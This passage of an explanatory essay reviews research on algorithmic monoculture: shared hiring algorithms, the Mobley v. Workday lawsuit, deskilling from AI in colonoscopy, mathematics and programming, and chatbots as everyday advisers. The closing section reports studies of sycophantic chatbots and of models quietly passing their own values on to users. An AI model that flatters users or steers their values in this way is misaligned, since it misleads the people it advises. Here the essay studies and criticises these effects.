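There is some evidence of narrowing in science. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), an analysis of 41.3 million papers, found that scientists who used AI advanced professionally while the range of topics shrank by 4.63 percent. Their work moved towards areas with plenty of data. The analysis covers earlier kinds of AI as well as chatbots, so a shared language model is only one possible cause. A smaller range may also be worth accepting if the remaining topics progress faster.

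Kaggle competitions provide a smaller example of a shared blind spot. Contestants can see how well their models do on one part of the test data, but the final ranking depends on a hidden part. Burtch found that severe collective drops in performance on the hidden part were about twice as common in the competitions with the most similar submissions. But similarity varied mostly by kind of task, so this doesn't show that AI caused the drops.

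Variety in style also matters because style carries information about the writer. According to Sourati and colleagues, rewriting by AI strengthens patterns associated with dominant groups and weakens others. It can also remove signs that help clinicians recognise depression. Some writers would welcome this loss, because the same signs let advertisers and employers guess at their personality.

A person who chooses a standard style for a job application may be exercising a new freedom. But if nearly all applications have the same polish, employers may start to see less polished ones as careless. Someone who would rather write in their own dialect is then at a disadvantage, even though each of the other applicants made a reasonable choice.

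## Hiring: one algorithm used by many employers

Kyle Behm applied for job after job, and every firm turned him down. He later learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which seems to have scored him lower because of a mental health condition. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil told his story in a 2016 book. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) discuss his case in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, where they ask whether shared algorithms do as much harm as many people think.

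Marking an applicant down for an illness seems wrong even if only one firm does it, so Behm's case can't show whether it matters in itself that employers share an algorithm. A better test case is a rule that wrongs nobody when only one firm uses it.

### An odd rule at one firm and at many

Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, imagine a manager who interviews only people wearing purple shoelaces. The rule is arbitrary in the sense that it does nothing for the employer's aims. It would be strange for a rejected applicant to complain about that, because the complaint implies that an employer owes it to applicants to pursue its own interests efficiently. Creel and Hellman find no such general duty. Rejecting people because of their race is wrong, and so is breaking a promise to use certain criteria, but neither is wrong because it is arbitrary. An arbitrary rule at one firm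 is only a nuisance, since the applicant can apply to other firms.

Software can acquire such rules by accident through overfitting, which means learning patterns that exist only in the training data. If the few Williams College graduates in the data all happened to be terrible employees, the program may reject everyone who went to Williams. If many employers use that program, or rival programs that learned from the same data, a good applicant from Williams will be shut out of much of the job market.

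Creel and Hellman argue that the moral problem is this wide exclusion, not the arbitrariness. Being shut out of most jobs or loans limits what people can do with their lives, so it needs a justification, and an arbitrary rule provides none. A rule that predicts performance well at least helps the employer, but that benefit may not justify nearly total exclusion.

The accurate rule fits the argument about ordinary operation better than the Williams example, which involves overfitting, a defect even when nobody has noticed it. With an accurate rule, the software works as designed and each employer acts within its rights, yet they all reject the same people.

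### Counting the people whom everyone rejects

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a way to measure this effect, which they call outcome homogenization. In hiring, it is the share of applicants whom every firm rejects, divided by the share one would expect if the firms decided independently:

H = P(every firm rejects) / (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₖ)

Here r₁ to rₖ are the rejection rates of the k firms. A value of 1 means that rejections overlap no more than they would by chance.

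Suppose three firms each reject 20 percent of the same 1,000 applicants. If they decide independently, 8 applicants (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8 percent) are rejected by all three. If they share one screening program and follow it strictly, they all reject the same 200, which is 25 times as many.

Real employers often reject most applicants, and then the ratio behaves differently:

| Each firm rejects | Shut out by independent screens | Shut out by a shared screen | Extra people shut out | Ratio |
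|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 | 200 | 192 | 25 |
| 80% | 512 | 800 | 288 | 1.6 |

In the second row, sharing an algorithm shuts out a larger number of additional people even though the ratio is far lower, so a low ratio doesn't mean that few people are affected.

Bommasani and colleagues tested whether sharing raises the ratio. They counted wrong predictions instead of rejections, which avoids treating every refusal as a mistake. In one experiment, they trained three models on American census records to predict whether people had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line and whether they had health insurance. The models learned either from the same people's records or from different people's. They ran similar tests on German credit records and a third dataset.

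In most comparisons, models that shared data failed the same individuals more often than models that didn't. In the credit tests, expected failure rates were nearly identical with and without sharing, so an accuracy check would have missed the difference. A check for racial bias could have missed it too, because in the census data the ratio for racial groups stayed close to 1 while the ratio for individuals was higher.

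Sharing a foundation model had mixed effects. In tests on photographs of celebrities, models trained from scratch failed on the same faces more often than models adapted from a shared one, the opposite of what the researchers expected. They suggest that the shared model's much broader training data kept the adapted models from picking up quirks of the celebrity photographs. Among the adapted models, failures overlapped more when the researchers left the shared model unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top of it than when they retrained the whole model. None of these experiments involved real hiring decisions.

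The ratio also depends on what counts as independent. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 applicants lack a licence that the job requires, and all three firms reject them. Each firm also independently rejects 100 of the other 900. Every firm again rejects 20 percent, but now about 101 people are rejected by all three. The ratio is nearly 13, although the firms share no software.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) found the same problem in published measurements of how much AI models agree. Earlier studies had compared models' actual agreement with the level predicted from their overall accuracy. But two unrelated models will agree more often than predicted if some questions are easy for both and others are hard for both. When Jo and colleagues accounted for each question's difficulty, in data on 72 language models answering 14,042 questions, the excess agreement shrank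 sharply and in some cases became slightly negative.

This does not prove that the models were independent. Researchers have to infer which questions are hard from the models' own answers, so a question that all the models get wrong because of a shared flaw looks like a hard question. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, they seemed hardly correlated, and the correlation appeared only as the researchers added other companies' models. Jo and colleagues also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

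Choosing a baseline in hiring is partly a moral decision. When every program rejects the same person, an analyst must decide whether to count that person as unsuitable or as the victim of a shared mistake. That depends on what ought to make someone suitable for the job.

### The same number of jobs

The three firms in the first example could each accept 80 percent of their applicants, but most employers have only a few posts to fill. Bommasani and colleagues conceded that if there are more candidates than posts, some people must be rejected everywhere. This point is central to Hedden and Raghavan's defence of monoculture. If firms with a shared ranking hire in turn, the first takes the top candidate and the second takes the runner-up, who is now the best candidate left, so rejection by the first firm does not lead to rejection by the second. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten go without,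 however the firms rank them.

Their smallest example has three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms that hire one person each. A shared algorithm can rank the candidates in six ways. In two of them, C comes last and gets no job. If the firms use separate algorithms, there are 36 possible pairs of rankings, and C gets no job in 12 of them. If all rankings are equally likely, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of getting no job under either system.

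Hedden and Raghavan then consider whether a shared algorithm is more likely to leave a whole group, such as people of one race, without jobs. One algorithm is more likely to rank a group last than 90 different algorithms are to all do so, but that doesn't settle the question, because people can miss out without coming last in any ranking. Suppose two firms are hiring one person each, and one ranks the candidates A, B, C while the other ranks them C, B, A. The firms hire A and C, and B gets no job despite coming second in both rankings.

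The comparison therefore depends on what one assumes about the algorithms. If every algorithm ranks some group last, a shared one is certain to exclude a group, while separate ones may not. If none does, a shared algorithm cannot exclude a whole group, but separate ones still could, in the same way that B was left without a job. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when a single ranking decides the outcome.

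Another version of the objection is that a shared algorithm seems to settle a candidate's fate in advance, while separate algorithms give most people some chance. Hedden and Raghavan reply that separate algorithms also settle the outcome once the order in which firms hire is fixed. They also question whether fairness requires a lottery among people who are not equally qualified. Even if it does, having some chance is not always fairer than having none. If one candidate should have a 90 percent chance of a job on merit and another should have a 10 percent chance, giving the job to the first is closer to those odds than tossing a coin.

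They are also not persuaded that a shared algorithm would leave the same people unemployed year after year. Any decent algorithm considers recent work and new qualifications, so its ranking changes. In the example with B in the middle, both firms could reverse their rankings the next year and B would still be without a job.

The same reply applies to the worry that a shared algorithm leaves people less able to improve their prospects through effort. Some of the control people have when algorithms differ is also unfair. Hedden and Raghavan cite a 2024 model by Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg, in which sending more applications helps a candidate find a better match only if firms use different algorithms. Different algorithms therefore favour people who are able to send many applications. A single algorithm may be easier to game, since everyone can study the same target, but a candidate who faces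 several can also pick one firm and game its algorithm.

### Shortlists and empty posts

These replies work best if the number of jobs is fixed and the software ranks every candidate. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that they assume both. They chose full rankings as the most extreme form of monoculture, reasoning that if the most extreme form is fairly harmless, milder ones probably are too.

When employers share a program that only passes or fails applicants, as many résumé screens do, fewer people can end up reaching any recruiter. Suppose ten firms each have one post, the same 100 people apply to all of them, and each firm's software passes ten people to a recruiter. If the firms share the software, the same ten people reach all the recruiters. If their screens are independent, about 65 of the 100 reach at least one, since the chance of failing every screen is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent.

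At most ten people get jobs in either case, and Hedden and Raghavan think that reaching a recruiter is often worth little to someone who doesn't get hired, apart from some encouragement or interview practice. But if the recruiters find half of the shared ten unsuitable, only five posts get filled unless the firms go back to people the software rejected. Firms can move down the list if the software ranks every applicant, but not if it only passes or fails them. Hedden and Raghavan do mention in a footnote that searches may fail when firms pursue the same candidates.

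Loans may fit the assumption less well than jobs do, because a bank may refuse everyone below a certain credit score and put the unused money elsewhere. Hedden and Raghavan suggest that lenders have a roughly fixed amount to lend, but they accept that with fixed cut-offs, people have a better chance when firms use different algorithms. They set that case aside for hiring because it amounts to assuming that there are more jobs.

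Their answer about repeated exclusion assumes a decent algorithm, but Creel and Hellman are worried about a flawed one. A Williams graduate can gain experience and qualifications but can't change where they went to college. If the algorithm ranks them last for that, it will do so every year. Someone will always be last when jobs are scarce, but it doesn't have to be the same person each time for a reason unrelated to the work.

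### Better for each firm, worse for both

Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that shared algorithms lead firms to hire worse people. This objection comes from Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), the best-known theoretical case against monoculture. Manish Raghavan co-wrote both that paper and the later defence of monoculture.

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms hire one person each, in random order. Each firm can use its own recruiter or a more accurate algorithm that is open to both. Recruiters make independent mistakes, but the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. They proved, under fairly mild conditions, that however accurate the recruiters are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm does better to use, whatever the other does. Yet both firms would hire better people on average if neither used it.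 They compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower because every driver has a reason to take it.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to an employer. A recruiter ranks the best candidate first 57.1 percent of the time, and the algorithm 59.8 percent. (The rankings follow the Mallows model, in which each swap of neighbours away from the true order multiplies a ranking's probability by 0.5 for recruiters and 0.46 for the algorithm.) The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires.

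| This firm uses | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own recruiter | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| The shared algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it. Each then gets a result of 1.236, less than the 1.241 they would have had with their recruiters. When the shared ranking puts the best candidate last, both firms miss that person, whereas a second recruiter often corrects the first one's mistake. The best candidate goes without a job 12.7 percent of the time with the shared algorithm and 11.6 percent with two recruiters.

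The loss in this example is less than half a percent, and Hedden and Raghavan describe the gap in the original model as modest. But in the model, the overall result is worse even though the software works, it is better than what it replaced, and every firm chooses sensibly. Kleinberg and Raghavan stress that this harm, unlike the crop failures that gave monoculture its bad reputation, doesn't require an unexpected shock.

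Peng and Garg found a larger effect in their model, which has many firms and many candidates. When firms use separate algorithms, a candidate gets an offer if their highest score is above a cut-off. As the number of firms grows, the better candidate's highest score almost always beats the worse candidate's, so firms hire only the best people. This holds only if very large scoring errors are rare. If they are common, the highest score is mostly luck and separate algorithms do no better than a lottery. A shared algorithm does help successful candidates in this model, because anyone who gets one offer gets an offer from every firm and can take the job they like most.

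Hedden and Raghavan accept that separate algorithms bring more information to hiring than one algorithm of similar quality. They add that separate algorithms explore more. If the first few recruiters on a platform scroll past someone's profile, the platform may take this as a sign of low quality and stop showing it. An unlucky start on one platform matters less when there are several. In their simulations, firms with separate algorithms hired better people over 200 rounds and were better at identifying the best candidates by the end.

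They also give reasons to expect a smaller advantage in practice. Recruiters share prejudices, such as overrating attractive people and underrating those with foreign accents, and algorithms learn from overlapping data, so their mistakes are not independent. A firm can also profit by finding good candidates whom the shared algorithm overlooks. In a generalisation of the two-firm model, when firms choose freely, the total value of their hires is never less than half of the best possible, and is usually much closer to the best.

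### Mixing algorithms

Hedden and Raghavan's main remedy is to combine the separate algorithms into one, for instance by averaging their scores. In a simulation with 1,000 candidates, firms that shared such an average hired the best people, firms with separate algorithms did almost as well, and firms that shared one ordinary algorithm did worst. They doubt that this is always practical. Averaging many hiring managers' opinions requires asking all of them, which may defeat the purpose of having an algorithm.

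Averaging the scores from several programs improves the quality of hires, but each applicant still gets the same score at every firm. Averaging also dilutes an odd rule that only one program has learned, but not one that all the programs learned from the same data.

Creel and Hellman prefer to spread the mistakes across applicants. In their example, ten of 1,000 applicants are qualified. Two programs each pick nine of the ten, but one misses Juan and the other misses Alice. If every employer uses the first program, Juan never gets an interview. If each employer's software instead chooses between the two programs at random, Juan has an even chance of being picked each time, and the chance that five employers all miss him is 1 in 32. The employers lose nothing, because the programs are equally accurate.

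This remedy requires several good programs that make different mistakes. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask how to produce them from a single dataset, so that someone who applies to many firms effectively gets more than one try. When mistakes come from random choices during training, rerunning certain kinds of training with new random choices helps because the chance that all the resulting models fail the same person falls rapidly as the number of models grows.

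Training more models on the same data doesn't help when the mistake comes from a gap in that data. The remedy is to collect more data. Suppose one qualified applicant in 1,000 has an unusual background. There is about a 37 percent chance that a random sample of 1,000 records includes no one like that, and every model that learns from such a sample may reject these applicants. With 5,000 records, the chance falls to 0.7 percent.

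### Mobley v. Workday

A federal court in California is considering a claim against Workday, which makes a widely used hiring system. Derek Mobley says that the company's software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him, as Hale (2026) reports in *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*. He alleges that the software had a disparate impact by race, age and disability, meaning that it put some groups at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it to. He claims that Workday acted as the employers' agent, not that it was his prospective employer. The court allowed the claims to proceed in July 2024, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025).

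In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally let applicants over 40 bring the age claim together. Her reasoning relied on the employers sharing a system. MLex's *Workday AI discrimination claims win preliminary collective status* (2025) quotes her as saying that whether the system disadvantaged older applicants was "susceptible to common proof", however much weight each employer gave to its recommendations. In July 2026 she refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that allowed applicants to bring such age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

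More than 15,000 people have joined. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the group. It also opposed further classes that could include millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday argues in effect that there is no monoculture. It says that two different companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to set them up, and that recruiters make the decisions. Lin has not ruled on these arguments and will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

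If Workday is right about the facts, its customers may screen applicants in hundreds of somewhat different ways, and the worry about one shared rule applies less. If the features rank people in much the same way everywhere, the judge's reasoning from 2025 still holds. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday, but that number doesn't settle the question, because many of them may never have switched the features on.

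Even a victory for Mobley would not address Creel and Hellman's central case, because disparate impact law protects particular groups, such as older workers. Applicants whom a shared program rejects everywhere because of their college would have no disparate impact claim unless the rule also disadvantaged a protected group.

Applicants may also be unable to tell whether the software played any part. To belong to the group, they must show that Workday's AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened them, and Workday says there is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority. It argues that applicants can't trace their rejections to its software, because they describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This also means that a rejected applicant can't tell from the rejection alone whether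 the next employer will use the same program.

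## Doctors, students and programmers: what people can do without AI

A tool can improve someone's work while making them worse at doing it alone. To test the claim that AI shapes what people can achieve, we therefore have to measure separately how well they perform with a tool and after losing it.

The options people still have also matter. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen uses the word "capability" for a real freedom to do or be something. He compares a person who is fasting with one who has no food. Both go hungry, but only the person fasting could choose to eat. Owning something doesn't guarantee a capability, since a bicycle is no help to someone who can't ride it.

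A capability doesn't always require unaided skill. Someone who has forgotten long division can still split a bill with a calculator. But some capabilities depend on what other people can do. A patient can choose an examination without AI only if some doctor can still do one well. That option could disappear even while everyone's results with AI kept improving.

### Colonoscopies without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for polyps, which are growths in the bowel. Polyps called adenomas can turn into cancer, so a standard measure of a doctor's work is the share of patients in whom they find at least one adenoma. AI systems help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

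*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. The system then switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so doctors still did many examinations without it. The researchers compared unaided examinations from roughly the three months before the system was introduced with unaided examinations from the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

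In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients afterwards. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI marking possible polyps become less focused without it.

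This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes could explain the result. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London said this heavier workload could have lowered detection. Osmani also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might only have changed their habits.

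Two details in the results support this caution. When the doctors did use AI in the later period, they found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, also below the earlier 28.4 percent, though not significantly so after adjustment. A change in patients or workload would lower both later figures. The fall without AI was also very uneven, from 37.5 to 22.4 percent among the five women doctors and from 25.2 to 22.4 percent among the 14 men, a difference that could be due to chance.

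Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter to the journal under the same title, accepted the finding but objected to treating it as a reason to give up AI. They argued that when a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and attend more to others, such as making sure the camera shows the whole bowel. They called this skill reallocation and compared it to the effects of calculators and autopilot. They said it becomes unsafe if hospitals don't preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is unavailable or misleading. They wanted hospitals to measure performance separately with and without AI, and to schedule practice with the system off. Three of the Polish study's researchers replied that they had meant to generate hypotheses, and called for better trials.

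A larger study in Norway found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. The table shows how often they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
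|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results differed significantly between the first phase and the last. A modest loss is still possible, since the experienced doctors' data are compatible with a fall from 28 to about 23 percent. The less experienced doctors had also gained well over a year of practice by the last phase, which could hide a loss. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect in Poland, where doctors were still using AI on other days, may fade once the tool is gone.

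Other research is also mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss in only one study, the Polish one. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported that trainees who had learned with AI did better in later colonoscopies, though the study included only six doctors. In *Reply to Henry and East*, another research team says that doctors in its study maintained their detection rates. So AI may make experienced doctors less attentive when they work without it, but there is little evidence that they lose the skill permanently.

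### Practising mathematics with a chatbot

For students, the worry is that they may never learn a skill at all. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested this with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. The experiment covered about fifty classes and four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some students practised with a chatbot that worked like ordinary ChatGPT, others with a version that gave hints but not the answer, and a third group with no chatbot. All of them then took a test without AI.

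| Group | Practice result, compared with no chatbot | Test result, compared with no chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot with safeguards | 127% higher | About the same |

The students with safeguards did more than twice as well during practice but no better on the test, so a teacher who saw only the practice results would have badly overestimated what they had learned. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that the students who used AI were also too optimistic about their learning.

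This experiment is a good example of ordinary operation, because the plain chatbot did what students asked and the students did nothing wrong by asking for help with practice problems. Because the versions were assigned at random, the experiment also shows that the chatbot's design made a difference.

In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect outside an experiment, using ten years of records from ALEKS, a math-learning website. Students can paste a word problem into a chatbot, but they must do the site's graph problems by hand. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9 percent relative to graph problems. There was a similar fall among high school students but none among ten-year-olds. Response times did not fall in this way on supervised tests, where students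 could not easily use AI.

In supervised tests, the odds that college students answered word problems correctly also fell by about 25 percent relative to graph problems. For a student who previously had a 70 percent chance of answering correctly, that means a drop to about 64 percent. The estimate is imprecise, and its confidence interval barely excludes no change. In unsupervised tests the odds rose sharply, which Rismanchian and colleagues take as strong evidence that AI explains both results. The rise suggests that students used AI in those tests, but it can't show that AI caused the fall in the supervised ones, because something else, such as a decline in reading, could have lowered those scores.

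Even a few minutes with AI can affect how well people work without it afterwards. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), adults solved fraction problems with or without a chatbot that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and set three more problems. People who had used it solved 57 percent of these, while the others solved 74 percent and skipped fewer. However, the researchers had excluded people who did badly in the first part, and AI helped weak participants avoid exclusion. A second experiment that corrected this found a smaller gap, 71 against 77 percent, and no significant difference in skipping.

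The participants had missed some practice, but a quarter of an hour is too short a time to forget fractions. They may also have been annoyed to lose the chatbot, especially as their pay didn't depend on correct answers.

### Learning to program

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin studied people who already had a related skill. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a library (a package of ready-made code) that none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

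The AI group scored about 4 points lower on the 27-point quiz and was not significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The programmers without AI had run into more errors and probably learned from having to fix them. They also reported learning more, so in this case people seem to have had some sense of the difference.

Quiz scores varied greatly with how people used the assistant. Four programmers who had it write everything averaged 39 percent, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65 percent. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the second group may have been keener to learn. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, and the researchers had told everyone to work as fast as possible, which discourages study.

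Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 people on a competitive programming website from 2018 to 2025. Yao couldn't see who used AI, but looked for signs of it, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. After ChatGPT's release, users with stronger signs improved less, by about 6 percent of the average gain. This pattern was not clear among people who had also qualified for elite contests that ban AI. Among recent entrants to one such contest, those whose practice had shifted most towards the signs of AI use tended to be on higher-scoring teams. Yao proposes that some people use AI in place of practice and others use it to practise better, and that the contests select the second group. This explanation fits the data, but strong programmers might also solve more problems at the first attempt because they are skilled.

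### When AI helps people learn

Other trials have found that people learn more with AI, even when they take the test without it. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay. On a test immediately afterwards, students allowed to use ordinary chatbots scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 percent. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead.

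These students spent a slightly smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching, which may explain why their result differs from the programmers'. The test covered facts and concepts, which people can learn by reading an explanation. People learn to fix errors mainly by practice. About a tenth of the AI users mostly had the chatbot do the work. They handed in better essays than students without AI, but when they wrote without the chatbot a week later, they had lost that advantage.

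The largest trial also had a positive result. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) let lecturers design AI tools for their own courses, mostly in applied science and mathematics. About 7,200 students took part, in classes randomly assigned to get the tools immediately or a term later. The tools included tutors that asked questions before giving answers, extra exam practice and role-playing exercises.

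Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations, enough to move an average student ahead of about 63 percent of the class. The true effect could be much smaller or nearly twice as large. The trial can't show which tools worked, and some of the gain may come from the attention lecturers gave their courses while designing the tools. Two of the researchers, Hamsa Bastani and Alp Sungu, also worked on the Turkish school experiment.

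Evidence from workplaces is mixed too. Yao describes a call centre where staff who had used an AI assistant still handled chats faster during its outages than before they started using it. In a three-month experiment with patent lawyers, senior lawyers who had used AI did better on a later task without it. Junior lawyers did no better on average, but more of them did either very well or badly.

AI tends to harm what people can do without it when it replaces the work that teaches a skill, but it can help when it explains, sets exercises or frees time for study. An ordinary chatbot will do either, depending on the request, and people under pressure to finish have a reason to ask for just the answer.

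### People who could not do it before

Tests without the tool are a poor measure of AI's benefits for people who had no good alternative. A blind person can point a phone at a letter and hear it read aloud, and someone who can't type can dictate. Testing them without these tools is like judging a wheelchair by how far its owner can walk without it. In Sen's terms, the tool gives these people a real freedom to read their own post or write to a friend in private, as long as it is affordable and works.

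Tutoring is a similar case, because most families can't pay for a private teacher. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutors with human ones for the GRE, an American entrance exam for postgraduate study, and found equivalent gains. That result matters much more to students who would otherwise have no tutor than to those who can afford a human one. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* suggests that AI can also help poorer students manage their own studying, provided it doesn't supply the answers.

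Novices often gain the most while they are using AI. In Norway, less experienced doctors found larger polyps in about eight more patients per hundred when they used it. But a Danish trial, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, found a clear gain only among experts. Overall, doctors in that trial found adenomas in 59.1 percent of patients with AI, compared with 46.6 percent without it. Patients whose adenomas are found benefit whether or not their doctor could have found them without AI.

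AI also lets some skilled people do things they couldn't do before. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) reports a survey of 331 developers at Microsoft, 36.9 percent of whom described taking on work that had been beyond their reach. These are self-reports, and developers may overrate their work in a field they don't know. But an experiment that gives everyone the same task can't detect this kind of gain.

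### Which skills are worth keeping

Few people regret that calculators have made them slower at mental arithmetic. Calculators are cheap and almost never wrong, and anyone with a rough sense of numbers will notice if they have pressed the wrong key. An adult who wants the skill back can practise for a few weeks. Leaving a skill to a machine under these conditions removes hardly any options and frees time for other things.

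Giving up a skill in exchange for AI's help is worse when people need that skill to check the AI. In an invented example, 100 patients each have one polyp, and a doctor working alone finds 75 of them. An AI system normally marks 90, and the doctor removes every polyp it marks. A doctor who keeps searching finds half of the polyps the system misses, but one who mostly waits for marks finds only a tenth of them. Then the clinic buys new cameras that the system handles badly, and the system marks only 60 polyps.

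| Doctor | Polyps found when the AI marks 90 | Polyps found when the AI marks 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps searching | 95 | 80 |
| Mostly waits for marks | 91 | 64 |

While the system works well, even the doctor who waits for its marks finds far more than 75, so giving up AI to protect that doctor's skill would harm patients. With the new cameras, the same doctor does worse than a doctor with no AI. The doctor who waits for marks may not realise this, because someone who no longer searches doesn't see what the system misses.

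Shen and Tamkin raise the same concern about software. In their study, the programmers with AI did worst on the questions about finding errors. People who can't find errors can't check AI-written code by reading it. They can run automated tests, but somebody has to decide what to test for. They can also ask another AI system to review the code, but systems with similar training may miss the same mistakes.

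Not everyone needs to keep such a skill. A hospital could have a few specialists review a sample of recordings, and most programmers could rely on good tests to check their work. But specialists start as novices, and AI is often best at the simpler tasks that novices learn from. Yao discusses a similar problem with surgical robots. The expert operating the robot needed less help from trainees, so the usual ways of learning surgery stopped working, and only some trainees found other ways to learn.

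Each hospital or firm may have good reasons to give routine work to AI and leave the training of experts to others. If they all do this, experts could become scarce even though nobody chose that outcome. There is no evidence yet that this has happened, and it would be hard to detect early. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that current data show much more about how people use the skills they have than about whether newcomers are acquiring them. A doctor needs several hundred colonoscopies to become good at finding adenomas, so a country that had let the skill decline would need years to rebuild it.

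## Chatbots as everyday advisers

People ask chatbots whether to leave a partner, forgive a brother or turn down a promotion. The answers could affect what people care about, as well as how they pursue it. By contrast, when a doctor relies on AI to find polyps or a student relies on it to pass an exam, AI may change how well they do, but their aims stay the same.

### Advice without a verdict

A chatbot can influence such a decision without telling anyone what is right. Suppose a woman writes that her father can no longer live alone, and asks what to do about her idea of a care home. The table describes two invented replies. Both are accurate and polite, and neither contains a moral judgment.

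| | First reply | Second reply |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions first | The effect on her job and savings | What her father wants |
| Lists as options | Care home, sheltered flat, paid carer | Living together, sharing the care with her brother, paid carer, care home |
| Treats as normal | Feeling guilty about a sensible choice | Rearranging work around a parent |
| Response to her own idea | Explains how to choose a good home | Asks why she is leaning that way |

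The first reply favours her independence and the second favours family duty, but she would have trouble finding a sentence that shows this. If the reply doesn't mention her brother, she may not think to ask him. Agreement is especially easy to miss, because explaining how to choose a home looks like plain help even though it treats the decision as made. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) notes that when someone states a view and asks what to do, a reply that only offers suggestions can amount to accepting the view.

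Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, call the wider process implicit value transmission. A language model's answers reflect preferences about what counts as a good outcome or a reasonable action, and these preferences come from its training and its developer's decisions, not from the user. People who take the answers for neutral information may adopt the preferences without knowing it, so a few companies could nudge the values of whole populations. The paper cites studies that found consistent political and moral leanings in widely used models, and trials in which models changed people's stated positions at least as well as humans did. These findings make transmission plausible but don't show that it has happened.

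A friend or a priest giving advice also starts with some points and leaves others out, but people usually know something about a friend's outlook, and another friend may have a different one. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno add that professional advisers are accountable for what they recommend, whereas someone who follows a chatbot's bad advice may have no recourse.

An assistant that agrees with everyone would encourage this woman to choose a care home and another woman to move in with her father, making each surer of the values she already had. But an assistant that always lists the same options first would push both women the same way.

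### Who asks, and who benefits

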